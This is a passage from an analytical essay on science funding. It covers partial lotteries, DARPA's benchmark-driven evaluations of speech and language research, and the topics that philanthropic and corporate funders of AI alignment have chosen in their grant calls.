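A scientist's death is an imperfect stand-in for a funder's decision. A leading scientist who loses a grant can still publish, review and criticise newcomers, perhaps with other funding. If outsiders are reluctant to challenge the leader, cutting the leader's grant might not bring them in. A death also breaks up a laboratory and ends the scientist's own research, which may have been the best in the subfield. Because so few of these scientists controlled grants directly, the study provides little evidence that funders created the barrier to outsiders.

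The result may not apply to new fields either. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure could help a young field by getting people to share methods and build on each other's results. Parts of alignment may still be that young. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to have an advantage wherever research needs expensive, specialised equipment, which might apply to work on the largest AI models.

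### Open calls and partial lotteries

Outsiders who don't expect to win may not apply, and then better reviewing can't help them. An open call is one way to reach them. For the medical school's competition, for example, the university's president emailed everyone. The organisers defined the subject by disease instead of by existing lines of research, and kept the proposals short. The applicants whose records the researchers had were much less established than the reviewers, with about a tenth as many publications on average.

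The experiment compared reviewers rather than types of call, though, so it can't show that an invitation-only competition would have attracted a narrower group. An open call also leaves the judging unchanged, so unusual proposals make no difference to a field if the reviewers reject them all.

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder then chooses at random among some or all of the rest. The best argument for this is that scores often can't separate the proposals near the funding line. In the medical school's competition, individual scores varied by about 1.7 points even after allowing for differences between proposals and for some reviewers being harsher than others. Suppose three reviewers with that much variation read each of two proposals, and one proposal would average half a point higher if a very large number of reviewers scored both. The better proposal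 would come out ahead only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

A lottery of this kind removes some false precision, but it doesn't correct a bias against novelty. Suppose a funder has 20 grants for 100 proposals, 20 of which are highly novel. If reviewers put only four of the novel proposals in the top half, a draw among the top half funds 1.6 of them on average. If reviewers instead remove the weakest 20 proposals, including eight novel ones, the draw funds three novel proposals on average. A draw with no screening would fund four, but it would also include proposals that reviewers had good reason to reject. Avin's simulations leave out this drawback. The main decision is therefore how many proposals reviewers may reject before the draw.

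Neither remedy is much use to a funder that finds its grantees through personal contacts, as the largest philanthropic funders of alignment mostly do. Such a funder would first have to advertise its grants, or at least list more candidates than it can fund.

None of the studies above tested a lottery, but a lottery would make the effect of funding unusually easy to measure. Its winners and losers differ only by chance, so it avoids the problem of unfinished work that made the Swedish calls and the HHMI grants hard to interpret. If the winners later do more work on the funder's topic than the losers, the money probably caused the difference. With 20 winners a year, a funder would need to combine several rounds to detect a small or moderate effect.

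To find out whether reviewers choose better than chance, the funder could give ten grants to the highest-ranked proposals and ten to proposals drawn at random from the remaining acceptable ones. Five years later, assessors who don't know which is which would judge the results. If the two sets did equally well, the ranking would have added little. The funder could also check whether the highest-ranked proposals covered a narrower range of topics than the others.

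## How DARPA's evaluations changed speech and language research

In its first decades in artificial intelligence, DARPA, the US defence research agency, followed the motto of J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing work from 1962 to 1964: "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million, more than $20 million in today's money. For years afterwards, leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. In the late 1980s DARPA changed its approach to speech and language research by choosing narrow problems, supplying the data, and scoring every team's results in the same way.

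Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) is the fullest account of how DARPA's evaluations changed speech and language research. It draws on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers.

### Money without measurement

Under the old system, DARPA's grantees helped plan its next projects. They knew so little about the armed forces that DARPA staff wrote the military justifications for their grants. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work they were funding. At meetings, the managers looked for signs that the speaker was nervous and watched how the other grantees reacted, although the grantees had an understanding not to embarrass each other.

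Researchers mostly showed progress through demonstrations, which are easy to arrange so that nothing goes wrong. NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* repeats an engineers' joke that sufficiently advanced technology can't be told apart from a rigged demo. NIST, the US standards institute, later judged many of DARPA's evaluations.

In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. Three years later he was much ruder about speech recognition, which he thought attracted money for the same reason as schemes "for turning water into gasoline". Koch and Peterson say that American funders largely lost interest in computational linguistics between 1970 and 1986 because of his criticism, apart from one last attempt at speech recognition.

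DARPA was measuring some of the AI research it funded well before the late 1980s. In 1971 it launched a five-year programme on understanding speech, with a numerical target. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes the goal as a system that could handle connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10 per cent errors of meaning. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy beat the target on time. But its training and test recordings came from the same five speakers, who could say only a narrow range of sentences, so a team could meet the target without showing that its system would work for anyone else.

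### The common task method

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had a small budget for speech recognition research and wanted to measure its results. He proposed a contest in which the team with the highest score on unseen recordings would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Researchers came to call this the common task method, or benchmarking.

The funder first chooses a task, such as transcribing speech, and collects recordings with correct transcripts. It gives every team most of the recordings for building and adjusting a system, and keeps the rest hidden. An independent judge then runs or scores all the systems on the hidden recordings using an agreed formula, and the teams meet to compare results and methods. The contest repeats at regular intervals, so the scores also show whether the field as a whole is improving.

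The hidden test matters because a system that simply stored every training recording with its transcript would make no errors on those recordings but be useless on any others. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) set out three conditions that together let a test score indicate performance on new examples: the test data must be independent of the system, they must be a random sample of the kind of data that matters, and there must be enough of them. If a system gets 10 per cent of words wrong on a test of 1,000 words, and errors are independent of each other, the score will typically be about one percentage point away from the true rate. With 100,000 words, the typical gap would be about a tenth of a point. Real errors cluster around difficult speakers and noisy recordings, so the uncertainty is larger.

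A common score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong word, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the speaker said. For example, if the speaker said "do not send the second convoy before noon", N is 8.

| System | Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
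| A | do send the second convoy before noon | One word left out | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| B | do not send a second convoy before noon today | One word replaced, one added | 2/8 = 25% |

A speech recognition system can have half the word error rate of another and still reverse the meaning of a command, because the formula gives "not" the same weight as "the". Researchers knew from the start that such scores were crude, but accepted them because decades of argument about whose theory was better had settled nothing.

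### Why statistical systems won

Charles Wayne, another DARPA programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987, with only two entrants, according to Koch and Peterson. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that works out which words most probably produced a sound. The statistical system won narrowly, which might have been luck. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won easily.

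A statistical recogniser chooses the words W that make the following product as large as possible:

P(sound | W) × P(W).

The first part is the probability of hearing this sound if the speaker said W. The second is the probability that somebody would say W. For example, "the fleet lost four ships" and "the fleet lost for ships" sound the same, so the first part can't separate them. But if "lost four" is fifty times as common as "lost for" in the training text, the second part favours the correct transcript by about fifty to one. The system can do this by counting enough examples, without rules about grammar or fleets.

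DARPA's method suited the statistical approach in two ways. The shared recordings and transcripts provided the data a statistical system needed to learn its probabilities. The scoring also gave no credit for explanation, so a linguist's system based on a careful theory of English would lose to an engineer's system that used no theory but made slightly fewer errors. Theory-driven linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", and their opinion had counted for more before the evaluations.

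The timing happened to favour statistical systems. Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s, but computers had been too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train them well. If DARPA had held the same contest in 1967, rule-based systems might have won. The contest helped sceptics see sooner that statistical systems had improved, but it did not cause the improvement.

The wider field then changed quickly. Church and Liberman (2021) report in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) were statistical in 1990, but almost all were ten years later. They don't credit DARPA alone for this. Researchers at IBM were already publishing statistical work on speech recognition and translation around the time of the first contests.

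### Who could take part

An agreed score let researchers compete without knowing anyone important. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that under the old system, students of the field's few leading figures were "in" and others were out. *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), by a former DARPA programme manager, describes contests in which groups without DARPA money could present results if they followed the same rules and let an independent judge score them. Many did so because a good result improved their chances of a grant from DARPA or another funder. AT&T, for example, joined the speech evaluations voluntarily.

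DARPA therefore got research it hadn't paid for, as the Swedish foundation may have when rejected applicants moved towards its topics. It also learned how well a group performed before deciding whether to fund it. This differed from asking experts to score proposals, because the groups had already done some of the work.

The former manager calls the contests a good way to weed out bidders who couldn't muster the resources to compete. But they could also exclude a small group with an unusual idea, which might need a whole working speech recogniser before it could test one new component. He also doubts that the method would suit fields whose members don't know each other's work well, and gives the social sciences as an example.

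Mark Liberman and Charles Wayne credit ten DARPA programmes over forty years with major advances in transcription, translation and the analysis of text. AI Magazine's summary of their article (2020) lists the ingredients as ambitious numerical goals, strong funding over several years, and the common task method. Both men took part in these programmes, so they had reason to see them favourably. It is also hard to credit the scoring alone for the advances, because DARPA supplied steady money and data as well.

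### What the scores left out

The method soon spread beyond DARPA. Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost everyone in the field came to use, and conferences began running corporate-sponsored contests. Over time, a record score became close to a requirement for publishing at the main machine-learning conferences, and by then DARPA could not have ended the practice.

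For the first 25 years, this didn't make the field uniform. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s used several families of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. All of them scored reasonably well with the computers and data of the time, and researchers also cared about qualities other than the best score. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods could learn from little data. Suppose one method gets 90 per cent right after a thousand examples and 92 per cent after a million, while another gets 70 and then 95 per cent. The plot shows that the first is better with little data and the second with a lot, but a table of best scores shows only the second method's advantage.

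Such tables gradually replaced the plots. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Training on graphics chips allowed it to be much larger than earlier networks. Koch and Peterson searched papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks grew very quickly, while the number on the other four approaches barely grew.

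They call the result a monoculture and say it came at the expense of other lines of research. Their keyword counts support only the weaker claim that other approaches lost share, which can happen in a growing field even if nobody leaves those approaches. The other approaches probably lost newcomers who would otherwise have joined, but the counts can't show how many.

Benchmarks also can't be the only cause, because researchers had used them for 25 years before the field narrowed. Koch and Peterson point to the arrival of large datasets and graphics chips, which helped neural networks more than their rivals, and to the companies that could afford both. In 2022 the US government spent about $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a newer version of their study, describes benchmarks and neural networks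 as reinforcing each other. Large networks were unusually good at raising accuracy, and they were so hard to understand that researchers had little besides accuracy to judge them by.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around neural networks and says the field might have taken many more years to accept them without benchmarks such as ImageNet. Benchmarks had earlier helped hidden Markov models gain acceptance too. An unpopular approach can win over a field that uses benchmarks if it can already beat the leading approach, but one that first needs five more years of work has a much harder time.

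This is the problem in Manso's model, where rewards for early success push people towards the established method. A doctoral student who needs a paper within a year takes less risk by adjusting the leading method than by trying a new one that may score lower at first. The former DARPA manager admits that competition tends to "circle the wagons" in this way. He thought the National Science Foundation was better placed to fund a broad search, and encouraged researchers who had some success there to "graduate" to DARPA.

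The small gains may not even be real. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine-learning research by its ideas, cites evidence that random variation between training runs can be much larger than the improvements papers report. Kenneth Church, who had helped bring statistics back into language research, complained in *Emerging trends* (2017) that papers were reporting "better and better numbers, but less and less insight".

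DARPA's managers could still make exceptions. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, then a young lecturer at Stanford, wanted to apply probability to problems that nearly everyone else in a DARPA programme was tackling with logic. She persuaded the programme's manager, David Gunning, to give her some money. The work went well enough that DARPA built the approach into the call for its next programme. Koller tells this story in Alspector and Dietterich's article, and DARPA had less reason to collect stories from people its managers turned down.

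### What researchers remember

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Older academics remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which did not require results or even a statement of work. Conferences were small, and people judged research largely by whether a machine had done something for the first time.

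One participant said that the demand for numbers became much stronger under Tony Tether, the director whose go/no-go milestones had put pressure on DARPA's grantees from 2001. This person recalled that earlier grants had gone to wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, whereas Tether's attitude was "show me the metrics". This is one person's recollection, but DARPA's plans from the period are consistent with it. In 2006 DARPA's managers said that their software translated text with 55 per cent accuracy, and they promised 75 per cent the next year and 95 per cent within five years.

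Participants disagreed sharply about whether the evaluations were good for the field. Some missed funders who would take risks, and said the new approach denied support to ideas that didn't score well right away. Others said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas and helped them abandon elegant techniques that didn't work. Both groups could be right, since an evaluation that exposes bad ideas will also discourage good ones that aren't ready yet.

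Critics of DARPA's demand for quick results point mainly to neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011. DARPA's record doesn't fit this criticism very well, since it started an eight-year neural-network programme in 1988 and a deep-learning programme in 2009, three years before AlexNet. This account comes from Dietterich and Joshua Alspector, who started the second programme. Koch and Peterson also attribute the decline to how slow and frustrating these networks were to train on the computers of the time. DARPA's demand for quick results may have made matters worse, but it was probably not the main obstacle.

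The study's sample may make the field look more content than it was. Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers at language, speech or information-retrieval conferences, and most worked in North America. People who left the field after their approach lost are mostly missing. One participant described linguists who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. In 2009, a group of speech researchers raised a similar concern in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, a review meant to identify promising directions that nobody had adequately pursued or funded.

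Nearly all the participants said that benchmarks were no longer enough, though many still thought them necessary. This partly resembles metric lock-in. Researchers have readily dropped individual benchmarks, and now often exhaust a new one within months, but they have kept the habit of ranking methods by a single score. Participants said that a better score was the only result that reviewers accepted without further justification, and this kind of career pressure can keep a doubtful measure in use. The habit may also be sensible, though, if nobody has a better way to compare thousands of papers.

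Some participants thought the narrowing was part of a cycle. After a breakthrough, people rush to apply the new method everywhere, and when the easy gains run out, they look for its flaws and for alternatives. But the most recent cycle was unusually concentrated. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT, a language model from Google, though not all of them used it. Shared software had made BERT much easier to use than anything else, so DARPA's evaluations can explain only a small part of this concentration.

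### Explainable AI

DARPA later funded research on explainability, one of the qualities that accuracy scores had left out. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, at first under David Gunning, the manager who had backed Koller. DARPA argued that soldiers, analysts and others would soon depend on systems whose decisions they couldn't understand, so they wouldn't know when to trust them. It asked teams to build systems that could explain their decisions while remaining accurate, and paid another team to study the psychology of explanation.

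This framing meant that DARPA had to measure how explanations affected people. A speech system can be scored against a correct transcript, but there is no answer key for a good explanation. DARPA's measures included whether users were satisfied with the explanations, understood the system well enough to predict what it would do, performed better with its help, and trusted it to the right degree. For example, an experimenter might show analysts ten photographs and ask which ones the system would misread. If analysts who had seen explanations guessed right more often than those who hadn't, the explanations had taught them something about how the system behaves.

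In a 2021 retrospective on DARPA's explainable AI program, Gunning and three colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of understanding them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong. If DARPA had measured only satisfaction, it would have missed the cases in which users liked an explanation that didn't help them.

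The variety of measures made the teams' methods harder to rank than speech recognisers, because teams ran experiments with different tasks and users. The retrospective also comes from people who ran or evaluated the programme, and it can't show how much of this research would have happened without DARPA, especially as many other researchers were becoming interested in explaining neural networks at the same time.

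The hypothetical deception programme could use a simple ranking because whoever staged the recorded lies knows where they are. To find out whether a detector helps people supervise a model, the funder would need experiments more like those in Explainable AI.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The history of the speech contests is good evidence of how a funder can change a field. Sears had a clear reason for proposing the method. Money and reputation came to depend on the scores, and groups took part to win them. An approach that experts had looked down on then won publicly. Participants describe these links, and the order of events fits this explanation. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the method the norm in AI.

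No one can know how much of the change in speech research DARPA's evaluations caused, because there is no second field with the same people, computers and ideas but no evaluations to compare it with. Several developments suggest that some of the change would have happened anyway.

The idea of a shared test predated DARPA's evaluations. Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, nearly disappeared in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. By then David Aha, a graduate student, had begun putting datasets online in a collection that became a standard place to test learning methods without the help of DARPA's contests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces machine learning's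 use of shared tests partly to this collection.

The field's growth may also have pushed it toward benchmarks. When researchers all knew each other, they could judge a result by asking around. The number of people publishing at ACL conferences rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and researchers in a field that large need another way to decide what to read. Some of the interviewed researchers saw benchmarks as a response to this growth, so the field might have adopted them even if no funder had asked for them.

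People's memories can't settle the matter, partly because the people who remember the contests best often ran them. Even simple facts are uncertain. Koch and Peterson write that Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, but according to his biography in AI Magazine, he started at DARPA in 1988.

DARPA probably brought the change to speech research sooner by paying for the recordings and choosing who received grants. Its influence is clearest in the choice of tasks. In the mid-2000s, its translation work concentrated on Arabic and Chinese, the languages that American intelligence agencies most wanted to read. Faster computers and a growing field might have led to benchmarks without DARPA, but not to this focus on Arabic and Chinese.

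## What philanthropic funders of alignment have asked for

Philanthropic funders of alignment have mostly chosen only the topic, and left applicants to propose a method and define success. In speech research, by contrast, DARPA chose the task, supplied the recordings and scored every team. The topics that alignment funders choose have changed a great deal. In 2015, an economist who studied unemployment could apply to the field's first large open call. By 2025, the largest funder wanted research relevant to language models and told applicants which topics to avoid.

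### The 2015 call

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran the first call for proposals with money from Elon Musk. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the call to research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. The example topics ranged from proving that software meets its specification to liability law, autonomous weapons and how a society with few jobs could flourish. The institute expected to spend only about half the money on computer science.

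The institute wanted projects that the National Science Foundation, DARPA or a company would be unlikely to support, but it chose them much as those agencies would. Experts in existing fields reviewed the proposals, and a panel ranked them. Reviewers rated each project's expected impact per dollar, taking into account the project's rigour, originality and feasibility and the team's qualifications.

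Nearly 300 teams applied to the grants program described in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), and 37 won, sharing about $7 million. The winners included three projects on learning what people want by observing their behaviour, one on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and a new policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

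Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid $1.2 million of this and later reviewed the results. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that he argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants, about a tenth of the winning projects. Open Philanthropy's impression was that these proposals would have failed in the first round without him.

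Daniel Dewey, who helped run the call and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked worth funding and probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. But eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and these people might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey hadn't evaluated the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements.

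Open Philanthropy also became more worried about relabelling, which the size of the grants may have encouraged. Many paid around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, so they gave established groups little reason to change topic.

The call may have done more by influencing larger funders. A National Science Foundation manager contacted Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, partly because of an open letter the institute published shortly before the call. Russell then pushed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to DARPA's Explainable AI programme but had no specific evidence for one.

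### Judging agent foundations

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked mainly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found this work unusually hard to evaluate because it fell outside any academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, one in ten seems a reasonable probability that an uncomputed digit of pi is a seven, but it is hard to say in general what makes such a probability reasonable. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

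Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper, and the funder commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss the work's quality and relevance.

Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce comparable output in one to three years without supervision. One paper was a clear exception, and its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it.

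The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That scenario now looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. Suppose reviewers had a 90 per cent chance of being unimpressed if MIRI had made real progress, and a 95 per cent chance if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should lower the probability of real progress only from 50 to 49 per cent after learning that the reviewers were unimpressed. MIRI had an obvious interest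 in this argument, but Open Philanthropy said it hadn't seen a compelling alternative way to judge the work.

Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. In the medical school experiment, by contrast, specialists gave lower scores than outsiders. Christiano may have understood the work better than the other advisers did. He may also have collaborated with MIRI on earlier papers, which is one reason Open Philanthropy asked for results from newer staff.

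Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It still made a grant partly because it might be wrong about research that other funders were unlikely to support, and partly because it thought the field needed some people who studied how standard approaches could fail. It also wanted the size of the grant to signal its attitude to MIRI accurately, which suggests that it expected others to notice.

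A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes this largely to a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction" by one outstanding machine-learning researcher. Logical induction was among the five results from 2016, but MIRI hadn't written it up then, so the outside academics hadn't seen it. On balance, the advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

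So the most thorough evaluation of an alignment agenda in these documents held for about a year.

### Deep learning only

In 2021, Open Philanthropy opened a call for "projects working with deep learning systems", which ruled out most work on agent foundations, however good it was. In the text of the call, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks
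- improving human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge
- interpretability
- making AI systems truthful and honest.

Applicants also had to explain how success would help prevent particular failures, such as an AI system that behaves well in training but pursues another goal afterwards. Staff members Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the account of risk behind the call, and warned that it might not represent the whole organisation's views. Researchers who expected AI to go wrong in a different way would have struggled to make a convincing case. When Open Philanthropy asked for comments on a draft that August, it said it was unlikely to add or remove any directions.

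Open Philanthropy was much less strict about measuring success. Applicants described the result they hoped for, and grantees wrote a three-page report every six months. Grants were for up to $1 million over two years and weren't renewable, though Open Philanthropy might invite the best grantees to apply for a larger, longer grant. These terms gave grantees some incentive to produce quick results, but there was no common score for them to try to improve.

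Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists awards worth $14.5 million and names 24 recipients, 19 of them at academic institutions. Seven worked on human feedback, seven on truthfulness and honesty, six on interpretability and only two on measuring and forecasting risks. Good Ventures' document of the same title (2022) gives a higher total of $16.6 million and some additional names.

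The call therefore got a group of established academics to take alignment money, but it's harder to say whether it changed their research. Many professors already studied how to make language models more accurate or easier to understand, so some may have relabelled existing plans. Open Philanthropy named only the winners, so outsiders can't compare them with rejected applicants.

### Paying for measures of capability

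In November 2023, Open Philanthropy began paying researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents, programs that let a language model use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon such agents might replace large numbers of workers, speed up research or cause a catastrophe. It excluded tests of alignment and of whether agents refuse harmful requests, so a project could succeed without showing whether an agent would do what people intended.

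The call set out three main requirements. Good scores should reflect ability at real work. The hardest tasks should matter enough that an agent that could do them would clearly have a large effect on the world. And scores should rise gradually as agents improve, because a sudden jump from almost nothing to almost perfect would give little warning.

Giving partial credit is one way to meet the last requirement. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent completes each one independently with the same probability.

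| Chance of completing each step | Score if all ten steps must succeed | Score with credit for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 70% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the agent seems nearly useless until shortly before it becomes useful. With partial credit, its improvement is visible much earlier.

Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million by July 2024, more than it gave in the deep-learning round. For example, its *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* records a grant of $547,452 to test models on work that software engineers, managers and accountants do online.

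Benchmarks like these might also speed up the progress they measure, as DARPA's did for speech recognition. Open Philanthropy consulted others about this risk (Ajeya Cotra, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 2023) but decided that the benefits were larger. Critics have since pointed out that some of the money went to professors who also build agents. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a second call for proposals, which covered benchmarks for catastrophic risks, better evaluation methods and access to models for outside testers.

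### OpenAI asks for help with its own problem

Companies have also used funding calls to interest outsiders in their research agendas. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in grants. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* described the problem as how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. If such a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably check whether it was safe to run, so training a model on human ratings might no longer work.

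The first direction on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. Researchers can test this by training a large model on a smaller model's answers, with the smaller model standing in for people. The direction was new, and OpenAI's own team published its first paper on it, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns 2023), that week. Academics who had never worked on alignment could therefore get money to extend an approach that the company had just announced. OpenAI also listed interpretability, AI assistance for human evaluators, and several other topics.

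Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for computing and other research costs. At least half the programme's total funding came from Schmidt's side, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. If so, OpenAI set the agenda for a programme it only partly funded.

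### The $40 million call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was larger and more specific about what the funder wanted. It offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough, and listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger next to three in which proposals would face a high bar.

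| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and strengthening safeguards | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Studying sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models more transparent | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from general principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight favourites were in the first two groups, which consist mostly of experiments on language models. The three areas with a high bar were new types of model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone choosing between areas to avoid these three and ideally pick a starred one. Projects outside the list could also win funding, but had lower priority. Every project had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly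 apply to them.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its choice of research areas. First, it thought AI agents might be able to do most office workers' tasks within a few years, and it wanted methods for keeping those agents under human control. Second, it wanted methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. It was "far from confident" that any existing technique would, and said the problem seemed to need fundamental research towards a theory of how AI systems behave.

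The high bar for new approaches to superintelligence is hard to reconcile with this second reason, because new techniques should be valuable if existing ones probably won't be enough. Part of the explanation may be that Open Philanthropy didn't treat all fundamental research alike. It starred a mathematical approach to estimating how often a model will do something rare and harmful, and set no high bar for theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly. Both start from the neural networks that researchers already use.

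Time may also be part of the explanation. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to produce anything useful, but added that there might still be enough time.

A high bar can also make sense if new approaches are difficult to judge and seldom good. Suppose a grantmaker has 100 hours to assess proposals. Proposals for experiments take five hours each, and one in five is worth funding, so the grantmaker can expect to find four good ones. Proposals for new approaches take 25 hours each, and one in fifty is worth funding, so the grantmaker can expect to find only 0.08 good ones in the same time. A good new approach would have to be 50 times as valuable as a good experiment to justify the time.

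But these numbers depend partly on who does the assessing. Someone with a background in theory might assess theoretical proposals in ten hours each instead of 25, and recognise good ones that others would miss. Open Philanthropy said that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and wasn't meant to be a ranking of the most important research. Applicants still had good reason to treat the stars and daggers as a ranking, since the same evaluators would decide who got the money.

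In the call, Open Philanthropy wanted interpretability researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label, because these were already the most widely studied method. It also starred practical applications of interpretability, after noting that few existing methods had beaten simpler techniques that don't look inside the model. A funder that follows a field closely can make such specific requests to discourage researchers from crowding into the same methods.

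Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. From the responses, it could learn how many people wanted money for safety research, but not how many wanted to work in each area, because it had told them which areas to prefer. If few people proposed new approaches to superintelligence, that might mean few had any, or that most had followed the advice.

Applicants first sent just 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Only those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which made it easier for newcomers to apply. But if Mancuso and Broström are right that the work of writing a proposal draws scientists towards a funder's topic, a 300-word note probably wouldn't have much effect on people who got no further.

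Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a single list of the call's grants, so we can't say how it divided the money between the starred areas and the rest. MATS, a research training programme, says on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* that the team responsible for the call made over $150 million in grants in 2025. If the team spent the planned $40 million that year, the call accounted for at most about a quarter of the money it granted.

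No general successor seems to have followed either, though the same page mentions future calls, which trainees might help to write. Writing a call usually involves long literature reviews and consulting many outsiders. Trainees might also recruit people directly to work on neglected topics. This could reach researchers who would never answer a call, but it leaves even more of the choice of topic to staff.

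### How grantmakers decide

Grantmakers investigating a proposal spend much of their time on the people behind it. Applicants may present their record selectively, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and to neutral experts who can judge the work, according to 80,000 Hours. One grantmaker described looking for whatever information would lead to a "no" the fastest, to leave more time for the strongest proposals. This saves time, but it could count against unusual research, because there may be an easy reason to refuse it, such as an applicant with no publications in the area.

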